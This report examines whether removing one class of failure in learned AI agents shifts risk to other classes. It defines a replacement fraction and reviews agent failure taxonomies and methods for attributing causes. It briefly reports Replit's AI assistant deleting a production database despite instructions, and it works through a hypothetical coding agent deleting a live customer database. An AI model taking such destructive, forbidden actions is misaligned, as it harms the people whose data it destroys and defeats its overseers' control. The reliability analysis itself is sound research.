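# Whether removing one class of failure shifts risk to others in learned AI agents

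## What it means for risk to shift

Taking the human driver out of a car removes the driver's mistakes, and letting a software agent work without a person approving each step removes the approver's mistakes. Other kinds of failure remain, and they may stay as frequent as they were, become easier to see, or grow. People tend to say that risk has shifted in all of these cases, which makes it hard to tell a safer system from one that fails just as often for new reasons.

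This report is about learned agents, which use a model trained on data to choose and carry out actions. Examples include an automated driving system and a coding agent that uses a language model to read requests, edit files and run programs. No one fully specifies what such a model should do in every situation, so an investigator often cannot trace a failure to a particular line of code.

### Faults, failures and rates

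Engineers who work on dependable computing have settled definitions of failure, error and fault. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal or external state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and many errors never reach the outside of the system.

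In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cruise blamed a model that guessed the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The fault was the built-in assumption about bus length, the error was the wrong estimate of position, and the failure was the collision.

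An operator error is a kind of fault, so it too is a cause that somebody has judged or supposed. The term means a failure that an investigator attributes to the person driving, supervising or approving the system rather than to the people who designed or configured it. "Error" has its everyday sense here. That attribution can be disputed. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed her bicycle across the road. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) records that the operator was looking away from the road for 34% of the time the car was moving. It also records that the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg and delayed emergency action for one second to rule out a false alarm, and that Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one. Analysts could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether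 to classify the crash as an operator error or a design fault.

A failure class is a named group of failures that share a cause, a mechanism or a place in the process, according to a stated rule. Its exposure is the amount of activity in which such a failure could have occurred, such as miles driven, tasks run or steps taken. Dividing the number of failures in the class by the exposure gives the failure rate, which measures how common the class is. GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) compares rates when it reports 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per vehicle mile for Waymo's driverless cars. The error share is the number of failures in the class divided by all failures. It does not measure how often the system fails, so model error can make up 40% of failures both in an agent that fails once a year and in one that fails once an hour.

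Severity is the amount of harm or loss that a failure causes. Avižienis and colleagues define a dependable system as one that avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also includes severity, and treats the risk from an agent's violations of its constraints as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity.

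### Two opposed claims

NHTSA's *Remarks* (2016), a speech by the head of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, cites the agency's figure that 94% of crashes trace back to a human choice or error. He said that if there were a way to account for all those choices, "we could potentially prevent or mitigate 19 of every 20 crashes". A later NHTSA web page, *Automated Vehicles for Safety*, credits automated vehicles with "the potential to remove human error from the crash equation". Both passages make an optimistic forecast of total crashes from the share attributed to human error. That inference is valid only if other kinds of failure do not cause more crashes once the driver is removed.

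IEEE Spectrum's article argues the opposite. Its author, a former senior safety advisor at NHTSA, heads one section "Human errors in operation get replaced by human errors in coding". On this view, human error has moved from the end of the chain of events behind an accident to the beginning, where mistakes are hidden and harder to mitigate. The article lists four crashes from 2021 to 2023 that the author blames on faulty software. The list shows that such crashes happen, but it doesn't include mileage, so it cannot show that software now causes as many crashes as drivers would have caused over the same distance.

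The idea is older than driverless cars, and earlier versions were more careful. In a 2002 lecture hosted on the USENIX site, *A New Focus for a New Century*, the computer scientist David Patterson included a slide titled *ACME: The Automation Irony*. It reads "Automation shifts some errors from operator errors to design errors", and adds that design errors are harder to detect, tolerate and fix. Because the claim covers only "some" errors, automation could still bring a large net gain.

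*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial process control, notes that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and want to eliminate him, yet "designer errors can be a major source of operating problems". Bainbridge gave no figures. She explained that people who had collected them were reluctant to publish because some types of error are reported more readily than others and analysts may disagree about where an error originated. Both problems still affect counts of failures by cause.

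Most of Bainbridge's paper is about the human operator who remains after partial automation. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, typically monitoring the system and taking over in an emergency. Manual skills decay without use, and she noted from studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. The paper therefore supports the claim that partial automation can make the operator's remaining work harder and lead the operator to do it worse. Only her remark about designer errors applies directly to a system with no operator, and there she describes what can happen without estimating how often.

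### Five things that go by the name of a shift

The two camps can misunderstand each other because "shift" refers to several different events. The simplest is the *share effect*, in which removing one class of failure makes every other class a larger share of what remains, even if its rate has not changed. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), a paper on the reliability of language models, collects fixes that each target one class of error. Letting a model run Python code eliminates most of its arithmetic errors, and constrained decoding, which restricts output to a permitted format, eliminates format violations. The paper reports that the errors left after each fix belong to a different class from the one the fix targeted. Any successful fix would produce that pattern whether or not the other classes had grown, so we cannot infer from it whether they did.

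In the share effect, one source of failure makes up a larger share of all failures without becoming riskier. If a model fails in 40 of 1,000 tasks before the fix and in 40 of the same 1,000 tasks after it, with the same consequences, then a user faces the same danger from the model and less danger overall. The model's share rises because the total number of failures has fallen.

*Unmasking* produces failures that nobody saw before. A coding agent that garbles a command at its third step stops there, so nobody sees what it would have done at the fortieth. Once a fix guarantees well-formed commands, more runs reach the fortieth step, and in some of them a fault that was already there makes the agent delete the wrong directory. These runs would have failed without the fix too, so unmasking alone adds no failed runs, although a late failure can do more damage than an early one.

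An *induced failure* occurs when a fix breaks a run that would otherwise have succeeded. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) examines systems in which a second model watches an agent and corrects it partway through a task. The corrections recover some failing runs but disrupt others that were going well, so they help overall only if they recover more runs than they disrupt.

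*Adaptation* takes longer to appear because users, attackers or a model in training must first change their behaviour in response to the fix. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents: "Oversight degrades the overseer". A supervisor whose agent has been right for months reads its proposals less closely and loses the practice needed to judge the difficult ones. A week-long trial would probably miss this decline.

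*Relocation* is the movement of human error from the operator to people elsewhere. *InSight-R* (2025), a paper on nuclear plant operation, observes that "unmanned" does not mean free of human error, since people still design, deploy, configure and maintain the plant and intervene in it remotely. A clear case occurred in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that a driverless Waymo stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. No crash followed. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had already recalled its vehicles in December, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of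 school buses since the start of the school year.

Relocation describes who makes the mistake, and it can coincide with any of the other four. If designers make no more mistakes after the operator leaves than they did before, their larger proportion of the failures is only a share effect. Mistakes by the remote agent in Michigan, however, add to the count, because a car with a driver doesn't need a remote agent.

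### The replacement fraction

To judge a fix one needs to know how much of the benefit came back as other failures. A simple ratio expresses this. Divide the rise in the rate of all other classes by the fall in the rate of the removed class, and call the result the replacement fraction. It is plain arithmetic and not an established statistic. In symbols, if A is the rate of the removed class and B the combined rate of all the others,

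replacement fraction = (B after − B before) / (A before − A after).

A value of 0 means none of the removed failures came back in another form, 1 means as many came back as were removed, and anything above 1 means net harm.

Suppose an agent fails in 100 of 1,000 tasks, 60 times through operator error and 40 times through model error. The company removes the operator, and the agent now fails in 50 of 1,000 comparable tasks, every time through model error. Total failures have halved. Model error's share of failures has risen from 40% to 100%, but its rate has risen only from 4% to 5% of tasks. The 10 additional model errors offset about one sixth of the 60 operator errors eliminated, so the replacement fraction is about 0.17.

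The share would have reached 100% in any case, as the table shows for the same starting point and four possible outcomes.

| Model failures after removal, per 1,000 tasks | Model's error share | Change in total failures | Replacement fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | −60 | 0 |
| 50 | 100% | −50 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 120 | 100% | +20 | 1.33 |

The opposed claims can now be compared using one number, the replacement fraction. NHTSA's forecast of 19 crashes in 20 requires a fraction close to 0. The Spectrum heading, read literally, implies a fraction close to 1. Patterson's "some" fits any fraction above 0, and Bainbridge gave no quantity.

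The fraction does not show why the ten extra failures occurred. Some may be unmasked, meaning they occurred in tasks that the operator's own mistakes used to cut short. Others may be induced by removing the operator, if he used to catch bad commands. Rabanser and colleagues describe the person who reviews a coding assistant's output as a backstop for its reliability, and an agent that acts alone has no such backstop. Automating a car likewise removes the driver's ability to avoid crashes along with the mistakes that cause them, which NHTSA's wording leaves out.

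Real fixes have replacement fractions above zero. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, distinguishes the "target risk" that a measure reduces from the "countervailing risk" that it creates, and cites early US figures for airbags. Driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. If the lives saved are treated as the fall in the removed class, the replacement fractions are about 0.01 and 0.2. The fraction thus differed greatly between two seats of the same car, and Wiener expected that a better design could both save more adults and kill fewer children. There is little reason to expect the replacement fraction for one fix in particular conditions to apply to another.

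The older literature on risk does not supply a reliable default assumption either. Whipple wrote in *Redistributing Risk* that when we eliminate one risk, another springs up in its place, but conceded that no one knows how common this is and that many, if not most, safety measures work without any conspicuous shift. Wiener thought it almost sure that three decades of risk regulation had helped more than they had hurt, but admitted that this is hard to test without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

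### When counts and losses disagree

So far the example has counted every failure equally. If each operator error instead takes one hour of rework and each model error takes ten, losses are 60 × 1 + 40 × 10 = 460 hours before the change and 50 × 10 = 500 hours after it. Losses rise even though the number of failures halves. The replacement fraction computed on losses is 100/60, or about 1.67, so the fix does net harm. This happens whenever a model error takes more than six times as much rework as an operator error, because the ten added model errors then take more rework than the sixty operator errors removed.

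Losses can also fall while the number of incidents stays the same. The NHTSA speech gives the example of an automated car that brakes hard for a child, causing the car behind to tap its bumper. If an inattentive driver would have hit the child, a minor collision has replaced a far more harmful one.

The choice of severity scale can determine, before anyone looks at the data, whether a fix counts as reducing risk. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations at 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for high, so the worst counts four times as much as the mildest. If operator errors in the example are low severity and model errors are high, the weighted total falls from 55 to 50. The fix becomes harmful at a ratio of six, which is outside the scale's range. An evaluator who believes that some model failures are a hundred times worse than an operator's slip needs a scale with a range at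 least that wide.

Average severity also has a share effect. Suppose the operator errors vanish and the model's 40 failures stay as they were. On the same weights, the average severity of a failure rises from 0.55 to 1.0, because only the serious ones are left, but severity-weighted risk per task falls from 0.055 to 0.040. Rabanser and colleagues report how often violations occur separately from how severe they are, and a reader who looks only at severity would wrongly conclude that risk had risen.

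Rare disasters are harder to handle because an average can hide them. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still score well. They also note that Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. If one of the ten extra failures in the example were of that kind, it could outweigh all sixty operator errors that the fix removed. A second trial of 1,000 tasks might not include any such failure.

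## Building a list of failure classes

The replacement fraction compares the removed class with all the others, so its value depends on how researchers define the classes. To build a list of classes, called a taxonomy, they decide what counts as a single failure, collect cases, label them, and then merge and split the labels until different people can apply them with similar results. These decisions affect whether a later count will show a shift.

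*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) describes these steps in unusual detail. It covers "agentic workflows", in which a language model plans subtasks, calls tools, looks at the results and revises what it does. Its taxonomy has 65 types of failure in 16 families, based on 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, a site where developers host code and report problems with it.

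### Choosing what counts as one failure

The simplest unit to label is a whole run. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used this unit to build MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes for teams of language-model agents, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* The modes are grouped into poor system design, misalignment between agents and weak checking of results. An annotator reads the complete record of a run (the trace) and marks the modes that occur in it. The labels show which modes occurred, but not the step at which each began.

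In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) considered a single label for each failed task too coarse. A label such as "incorrect information retrieval" could mean that the agent misread a tool's output, never fetched the data or misunderstood the task, and each of these needs a different fix. They therefore divided tasks into subtasks, one for each tool call, and split any call that contained more than one logical operation. For instance, they split changing a flight booking into judging whether the airline's rules allow the change and making the change. They defined a failure as the first unsuccessful subtask in a run, and ignored mistakes that the agent corrected without affecting the outcome. They derived six failure modes from 142 failed traces.

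Li and colleagues use a smaller unit, the episode, which is the evidence of one failure occurrence, with its symptom and context and, where available, its trigger, the responsible component or the fix. A GitHub discussion can describe several failures and can mention the same failure in several comments. A language model that had no access to the taxonomy split each discussion into single-fault steps, and the researchers inspected the boundaries by hand. Of the 467 discussions that contained usable failures, 301 produced more than one episode, so the episodes are not independent incidents.

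How unmasking looks in the data depends on the unit counted. Suppose an agent fetches the wrong customer record and then miscalculates the refund, as it would have done with any record. If only the first failed subtask counts, this run is a retrieval failure. Once a fix makes retrieval reliable, the same run becomes a calculation failure, so calculation failures appear to have increased. An analyst who counts every failure episode records the miscalculation both before and after the fix, and sees only a fall in retrieval failures. For this run, the replacement fraction is 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second, although the agent's behavior is the same in both cases. Neither rule can record a mistake in a step the agent never reached because it stopped early.

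### Collecting cases and giving them labels

Li and colleagues searched three research databases for papers from the five years up to mid-2025. They also searched GitHub, combining terms for agent systems with words such as "timeout", "loop" and "wrong tool". This search returned 5,313 distinct problem reports and proposed code changes. Filtering and cleaning left 995, of which 467 contained at least one qualifying failure. From the 3,654 candidate steps in these, the researchers kept 1,196 as episodes, which came from 229 software projects. The sample excludes failures that nobody wrote up in public.

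They labelled the records from papers first, using open coding, which means that the analyst describes each case without a preset list and lets categories form from the descriptions. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, applied a similar method to 900 traces, 30 for each of three models on ten tasks. Roig found four recurring patterns:

- acting before checking, for example by guessing how a database is organised
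- replacing a missing item with a plausible alternative
- drawing wrong conclusions from irrelevant data
- breaking down under load, with malformed tool calls and endless repetition

Roig read the traces one model at a time and, whenever a pattern appeared in a later model, checked whether earlier models had shown it too. Without that check, the models read last would seem to fail in more ways only because the reader had learned what to look for. The same bias can arise when an analyst reads the failures from before a fix before reading those from after it.

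Cemri and colleagues continued open coding until they found no new kinds of failure in further traces. They deliberately left inefficiency out of MAST, so a team of agents that reaches the right answer using ten times the necessary resources has no MAST failure. In Aegis, an agent fails if it runs out of its allotted turns or tokens (the units of text that a language model processes). A fix that made agents more thorough but slower could therefore look harmful under Aegis but not under MAST.

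### Merging and splitting by written rules

Open coding produces overlapping labels, so Li and colleagues consolidated theirs using three written rules. They merged labels that referred to the same mechanism. They split failures that looked alike but differed in their cause, the signal that would reveal them or the repair they needed. They kept a category only if it gave engineers information that the existing categories did not.

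Under the second rule, a failed tool call is "agentic" if the agent invented a wrong argument for the tool, because the agent could have avoided the failure. It is "non-agentic" if the request was valid but the external service was down. It can be "mixed" if the service returned malformed data and the agent neglected to check it. The user sees much the same thing in all three cases. Among the GitHub episodes, 618 were agentic (51.7%), 568 non-agentic (47.5%) and ten mixed (0.8%).

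Each episode also gets one of five labels for workflow stage, from the model's training to its final answer, and one of six labels for capability, such as reasoning or carrying out actions. Further rules cover borderline cases. For example, choosing a bad tool while making a plan belongs to the planning stage, while calling the right tool with malformed arguments belongs to execution.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because several causes can interact. This preserves more information than a single label would, but the class counts then add up to more than the number of failures.

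To find out whether the rules work, two people label the same cases separately and compare results. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when the labels match only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they match fully. In their pilot, Li and colleagues obtained only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because boundary cases were ambiguous and annotators read the finer labels inconsistently. The team rewrote the definitions and rules before the main round of labelling. A second annotator, who had not seen the earlier labels, later labelled a sample of 150 GitHub episodes and 80 records from papers.

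| Label | Kappa, GitHub | Kappa, papers |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic, non-agentic or mixed | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Workflow stage | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Capability | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Failure type | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Cemri and colleagues' annotators started with a lower kappa, 0.24 in the first round. After redefining, splitting, merging, adding and removing modes, they reached higher kappas of 0.92 and 0.84 on new sets of traces. MAST's 14 modes are easier to learn than 65 types, so the higher figures don't mean that its definitions are better.

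Disagreement at the level of Li and colleagues' final figures could still hide a shift. In the earlier example, model errors rose from 40 to 50 after the company removed the operator. If the labellers had mistaken ten of the operator errors for model errors, the count of model errors would be 50 both before and after, and the replacement fraction would be 0 instead of 0.17.

### Testing the list on a second source

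Li and colleagues built a list from papers, then applied it to the GitHub episodes. They coded an episode if it matched an existing definition and set it aside if it did not. They added a type only when several GitHub records showed the same mechanism and no existing category covered it. Whenever they added, split, merged or renamed a type, they rechecked the records they had already coded so that the whole dataset used one version of the list. They froze the list when they rechecked the records and found no more recurring mismatches.

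The two sources gave very different pictures, as a selection of their results shows.

| Share of records | Papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| External service or tool failed | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| Agent misused a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Badly formatted input | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| Agent misinterpreted what it perceived | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Agent planned badly | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Any failure during execution | 30.7% | 77.3% |

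A list drawn from papers alone would have had no examples of badly formatted input, which accounted for 65 GitHub episodes. When Li and colleagues restricted the papers to 22 empirical studies of language-model agents, the gap in execution failures between the papers and GitHub was still 47 percentage points. These figures describe the failures each source makes visible, so Li and colleagues do not conclude that planning failures are rare in practice. Developers can report the error message from a service outage, but a poor plan may not produce one.

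These figures are also shares of errors, and they don't include the number of runs in which failures could have occurred. If a company classifies failures from its own research before releasing an agent and from customers' bug reports afterwards, it could see planning failures fall and tool failures rise even if the agent hasn't changed. To measure a shift, the company has to collect cases the same way before and after the fix.

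Li and colleagues froze the list and then tested it on 12 studies from July 2025 to September 2026 that they had not used to build it. Of the 69 failure records in these studies, 68 fitted an existing type. The other record, which concerned "context collapse", may need a new type. This is good evidence that the list covers later papers, but weaker evidence that it covers later failures in the field, because none of the new records came from GitHub. The 65 types also include general labels for cases whose details are unclear, which makes it easier for records to fit.

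### What the comparison with MAST measures

Li and colleagues also checked how much of their material MAST could describe by matching their 65 types to its 14 modes. They found that 63% of GitHub episodes and 67% of the records from papers belonged to types with no MAST counterpart. They then inspected 50 randomly chosen episodes individually and judged that 39 (78%) fit none of MAST's modes, compared with 33 based on the type matching.

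The two methods produced similar totals but agreed on only 36 of the 50 episodes. Both usually returned "no counterpart", so they would have agreed on about 59% of episodes by chance. The published counts imply a kappa of roughly 0.32, about as low as in the pilot. The 63% is therefore a rough estimate, and the closer inspection suggests the true figure for these episodes may be higher.

Both methods support the conclusion that MAST has no category for many failures of tools, external services and runtime environments, which is unsurprising for a taxonomy of coordination between agents. Each of the 14 MAST modes corresponds to at least one type identified by Li and colleagues, who acknowledge that MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents work together. Their test measures only whether a failure fits a category in MAST, not whether MAST's labels are accurate or useful for the failures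 it covers, or what proportion of failures in deployed systems it would miss.

A list's coverage also changes with the design of the system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep separate private information and act for different people. Three MAST modes (losing the conversation history, resetting the conversation and repeating steps) do not arise there because they presuppose that the agents share one process. Other failures in that setting have no MAST equivalent. A developer who moved from a shared process to this design and kept counting with MAST would see three modes disappear, and would have no category for some of the failures that replaced them.

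### One incident under three schemes

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, sort ten failure modes into three groups by where each shows up in a run. Reasoning failures include overlooking relevant information and ignoring instructions. Control-flow failures are repeating steps, stopping too early and continuing after the task is finished. Action failures include calling a tool incorrectly. When a run contains several errors, they look for the "decisive error", the one that best explains the bad outcome. They prefer this to the first error because capable agents often recover from early mistakes.

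They illustrate the difference with a run from Who&When, a public dataset of agent failures. A web-browsing agent needed information about some series, including their ratings and numbers of seasons. At step 4 it returned a page of search results without extracting any of this information. Around steps 11 and 15 it kept clicking on the same page and getting the same view, even after a coordinating agent had given it more precise instructions. Finally, a content filter rejected a request to the language model, and the run stopped.

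The dataset's annotators marked step 4 as the mistake. Bi and colleagues think that step was a plausible part of a search and that the later repetition was more decisive. The table applies the published rules of three taxonomies to the same run.

| Scheme | What it counts | Class of this incident |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | First failed subtask | Exploration failure: the agent did not gather the information it needed |
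| Bi and colleagues | Decisive error | Control-flow failure: the agent repeated its steps |
| Li and colleagues | Every single-fault episode | Agentic failures to extract the data and to react to feedback, plus a rejected request |

The rejected request is a non-agentic failure if the filter malfunctioned, and arguably a mixed one if text the agents wrote triggered it. An analyst who classified runs by their last visible symptom would record an infrastructure failure and ignore the browsing agent.

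Suppose a developer adds a mechanism that interrupts repetition, and the agent then gives up without having found the ratings. Under Bi and colleagues' rule, the run moves from one failure class to another. Aegis still records an exploration failure. Li and colleagues' method records one fewer episode. Two people may therefore disagree about whether this fix shifted risk only because they are using different lists.

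### What a list needs if it is to detect a shift

The list has to be complete and frozen before the fix. A class added afterwards has an earlier count of zero by default, so it will seem to have grown. When a new class is unavoidable, the analyst should also relabel the old failures, as Li and colleagues did after each change.

Song and colleagues' results show how a list fixed in advance can be useful. They changed the agent's tools but not the agent itself. For instance, they made a tool that returned medical records also report how many remained, and they made other tools sort their results or check requests against an airline's rules. The counts below are for the model GPT-4.1, combined across their five sets of tasks (150 tasks in all).

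| First failure in the run | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Did not find the necessary information | 13 | 2 |
| Lost track of its position | 3 | 1 |
| Processed a tool's output wrongly | 14 | 6 |
| Broke a rule of the domain | 4 | 4 |
| Ran out of turns or tokens | 12 | 8 |
| Did not follow the user's instructions | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 53 | 32 |

The changes targeted the first five classes, which together fell by 25. The sixth class, failures to follow instructions, rose by four, which gives a replacement fraction of 0.16. Song and colleagues had no remedy for this class and included it only for completeness, but without it the results would not have shown the rise.

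The medical tasks show a larger shift between the targeted classes. Failures to find information fell from ten to zero, while failures from running out of turns or tokens rose from zero to four because the agents now read more of each patient's records. Song and colleagues interpret these new failures as ones the earlier failures had masked. The numbers are small enough for chance to matter, and the tasks are the ones the researchers had studied when designing the changes. On tasks they had set aside, success rates improved by an average of 7.0 percentage points, compared with 11.8 on the tasks they had studied.

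A list must also cover people and infrastructure. Neither Aegis nor Bi and colleagues' taxonomy covers them fully, and neither has a class for mistakes by the person supervising the agent. Li and colleagues' top-level division is wider, but it groups people with failed services as conditions outside the agent. It would put the wrong answer that a remote worker in Michigan gave to a Waymo in Austin in the same top-level class as a network outage. If human error moved from an operator to remote staff, the top-level counts might not change. Detecting such shifts requires separate classes for operators, remote staff, those who design or configure the system, and infrastructure.

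Some failures will not fit any named class, so the list needs a residual class whose cases somebody reads regularly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which teams of agents produced poor forecasts. Two clearly matched a MAST mode, but the third, in which the agents settled on a middle value while seeking consensus, had only an approximate match. Forcing such a case into the nearest class hides it. Li and colleagues' general label for non-agentic failures covered 77 GitHub episodes, making it the third most common type in that source. Growth in a residual class of that size after a fix could be the first sign of a new kind of failure.

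Finally, the list should separate symptoms from causes. Of the 771 GitHub episodes in which an action failed during execution, Li and colleagues attributed 61% to conditions outside the agent and 39% to the agent. If the list had a single class for failed actions, a fix that made the agent more careful could appear useless because outside services failed more often that month. The two kinds of failure also tend to need different repairs. In a sample of 50 of these episodes, 17 had a visible fix. Developers made the fix outside the agent for all ten failures with outside causes, and inside the agent for four of the seven failures it caused.

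The name of Roig's pattern of breaking down under load includes a suspected cause, so anyone who uses the label also accepts that explanation. Song and colleagues named one of their classes after what went wrong, the incorrect processing of a tool's output, and investigated the cause separately. When they gave the model only the information needed for a calculation it had got wrong, it consistently got the calculation right, so they concluded that the surrounding text had distracted it. If that explanation is wrong, the failures can stay in the same class and the counts will not change.

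## Assigning a cause to each failure

Most failures have several causes, and removing any one of them would often have prevented the harm. But an analyst who wants the classes' shares of failures to add up to 100% must assign each failure to one class. Two analysts with different rules for choosing that class can therefore get different shares from the same failures.

### Five rules applied to one deletion

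In a hypothetical case, a developer asks a coding agent to delete an old test database. Months earlier, a platform engineer had given the agent's account permission to delete live databases too. An inventory service returns an outdated list that labels the live customer database as a test copy. The agent chooses that database without checking its contents, which include orders from that morning. It proposes a delete command, the developer approves it after a glance, and the company loses its customer data.

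| Rule | Cause chosen | Operator | Model | Configuration | Outside service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last event before the harm | Hasty approval | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First error in the run | Outdated list | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Nearest the agent's decision | Missing check | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Cheapest to fix | Broad permission | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Multiple labels, split equally | All four | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

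The last event is usually clear in the logs, and crash investigators often name something close to it as the "critical reason". But treating the last event as the cause puts most of the blame on people who act late in the chain, such as approvers. If the cause is instead the first error in the run, it is the outdated list, because the engineer set the permission before the run began. An engineer who wants to prevent a repeat may prefer the cause that is easiest to fix, and restricting the permission takes one line of configuration. That is a sensible way to choose a repair but a poor basis for an error share, because an old failure would change class whenever a different repair became the easiest.

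Splitting a failure equally between its four causes is also arbitrary, because nothing in the case shows that they mattered equally. An analyst can instead count each cause in full, in which case the operator and the other three each contributed to 100% of these failures.

Now suppose the company drops the approval step, the agent behaves exactly as before, and the same deletion happens again. The last event is now the agent's command, so the last-event rule moves the deletion from the operator class to the model class, and the replacement fraction is 1. The first-error rule still assigns it to the inventory service, so no class changes. Equal splitting raises the share of each of the three remaining causes from 25% to 33%.

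### Corrections that would have saved the run

Researchers who study teams of language-model agents mostly use a version of the first-error rule. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have made the failed run succeed. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest.

In the invented deletion example, correcting any one of the four causes would have saved the database. The correction test therefore rules out only irrelevant mistakes, and the tie-break chooses among the relevant ones. The formal definition also covers only actions taken by agents. This excludes the platform engineer, the developer and the inventory service, so the deletion would count as the agent's mistake.

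The result also depends on what the analyst assumes about later steps. Zhang and colleagues assume that once the mistake is corrected, the later actions are adjusted to be correct as well. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the test as running the system again from the corrected step, after which it may make new mistakes. The two definitions give different results for the agent described earlier, which fetches the wrong customer record and would miscalculate the refund from any record. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, fetching the wrong record is the decisive error. Under the *ReCast* definition, the run has no decisive error, because correcting the record still leaves the miscalculation, and correcting only the calculation leaves the wrong record. These are the runs in which unmasking occurs. Annotators normally imagine the correction, but only an experiment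 can show whether it would have worked.

### Measuring agreement between labellers

Suppose two people label the same 100 failures as operator errors or model errors.

| | Second person: operator | Second person: model |
|---|---|---|
| First person: operator | 50 | 10 |
| First person: model | 10 | 30 |

They agree on 80 failures. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because each of them chose "operator" 60% of the time. Two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible:

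kappa = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58.

This is slightly below the 0.61 to 0.79 that Li, Bahsoon and Chen reached with their final rules. The labellers disagree about 20 failures, but their disagreements cancel out, so both report an operator share of 60%.

Disagreements distort an error share more when they all go in the same direction. Suppose the two people again agree on 80 failures, 40 of each class, but the first calls all the other 20 operator errors and the second calls them all model errors. Chance agreement is now 48%, so kappa rises to 0.62, even though the operator share is 60% by the first person's labels and 40% by the second's. Anyone publishing error shares should therefore give each labeller's totals as well as kappa.

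Labelling errors can also look like a shift in risk. Suppose a change to an agent has no effect, and there are 60 operator errors and 40 model errors both before and after it. Labellers mistake 10% of model errors for operator errors in both periods. They mistake 10% of operator errors for model errors before the change and 30% after it, perhaps because new logs show more of the model's reasoning and so more of its slips. The number of errors labelled as model errors rises from 42 to 54, while the number labelled as operator errors falls from 58 to 46.

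The apparent replacement fraction is 12/12, or 1. Labelling drift between two classes always gives this value, because every case that leaves one class enters the other. An evaluator who finds a fraction near 1 and an unchanged total should suspect the labelling first. Much of the risk goes away if the same people label the failures from both periods together, in mixed order and without seeing the dates.

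Such drift could easily occur with real agent runs. Zhang and colleagues had three experts label 184 failed runs, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. The experts discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed on one answer per run, but that answer does not show how contestable the case was.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the disagreements among its three experts, who independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. Some of the disagreement may come from how readily each expert marks minor mistakes. The paper also describes a more basic disagreement, in which one analyst considers it an error for an agent to start by writing code instead of searching the web,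 while another considers it a reasonable plan. A better-written definition of "error" would not necessarily resolve this.

### Finding the agent and step automatically

Labelling by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues' experts spent 84 hours labelling the 184 runs, from 127 systems, that make up the Who&When dataset. The researchers then tested whether a language model, GPT-4o, could find the responsible agent and the decisive step. They showed it the whole record at once, showed it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or had it repeatedly choose which half of the record contained the mistake.

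Reading the whole record was the best way to identify the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading step by step was the best way to identify the exact step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing. Agent accuracy is the easier measure because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, a method can name the right agent but choose the wrong step within that agent's work.

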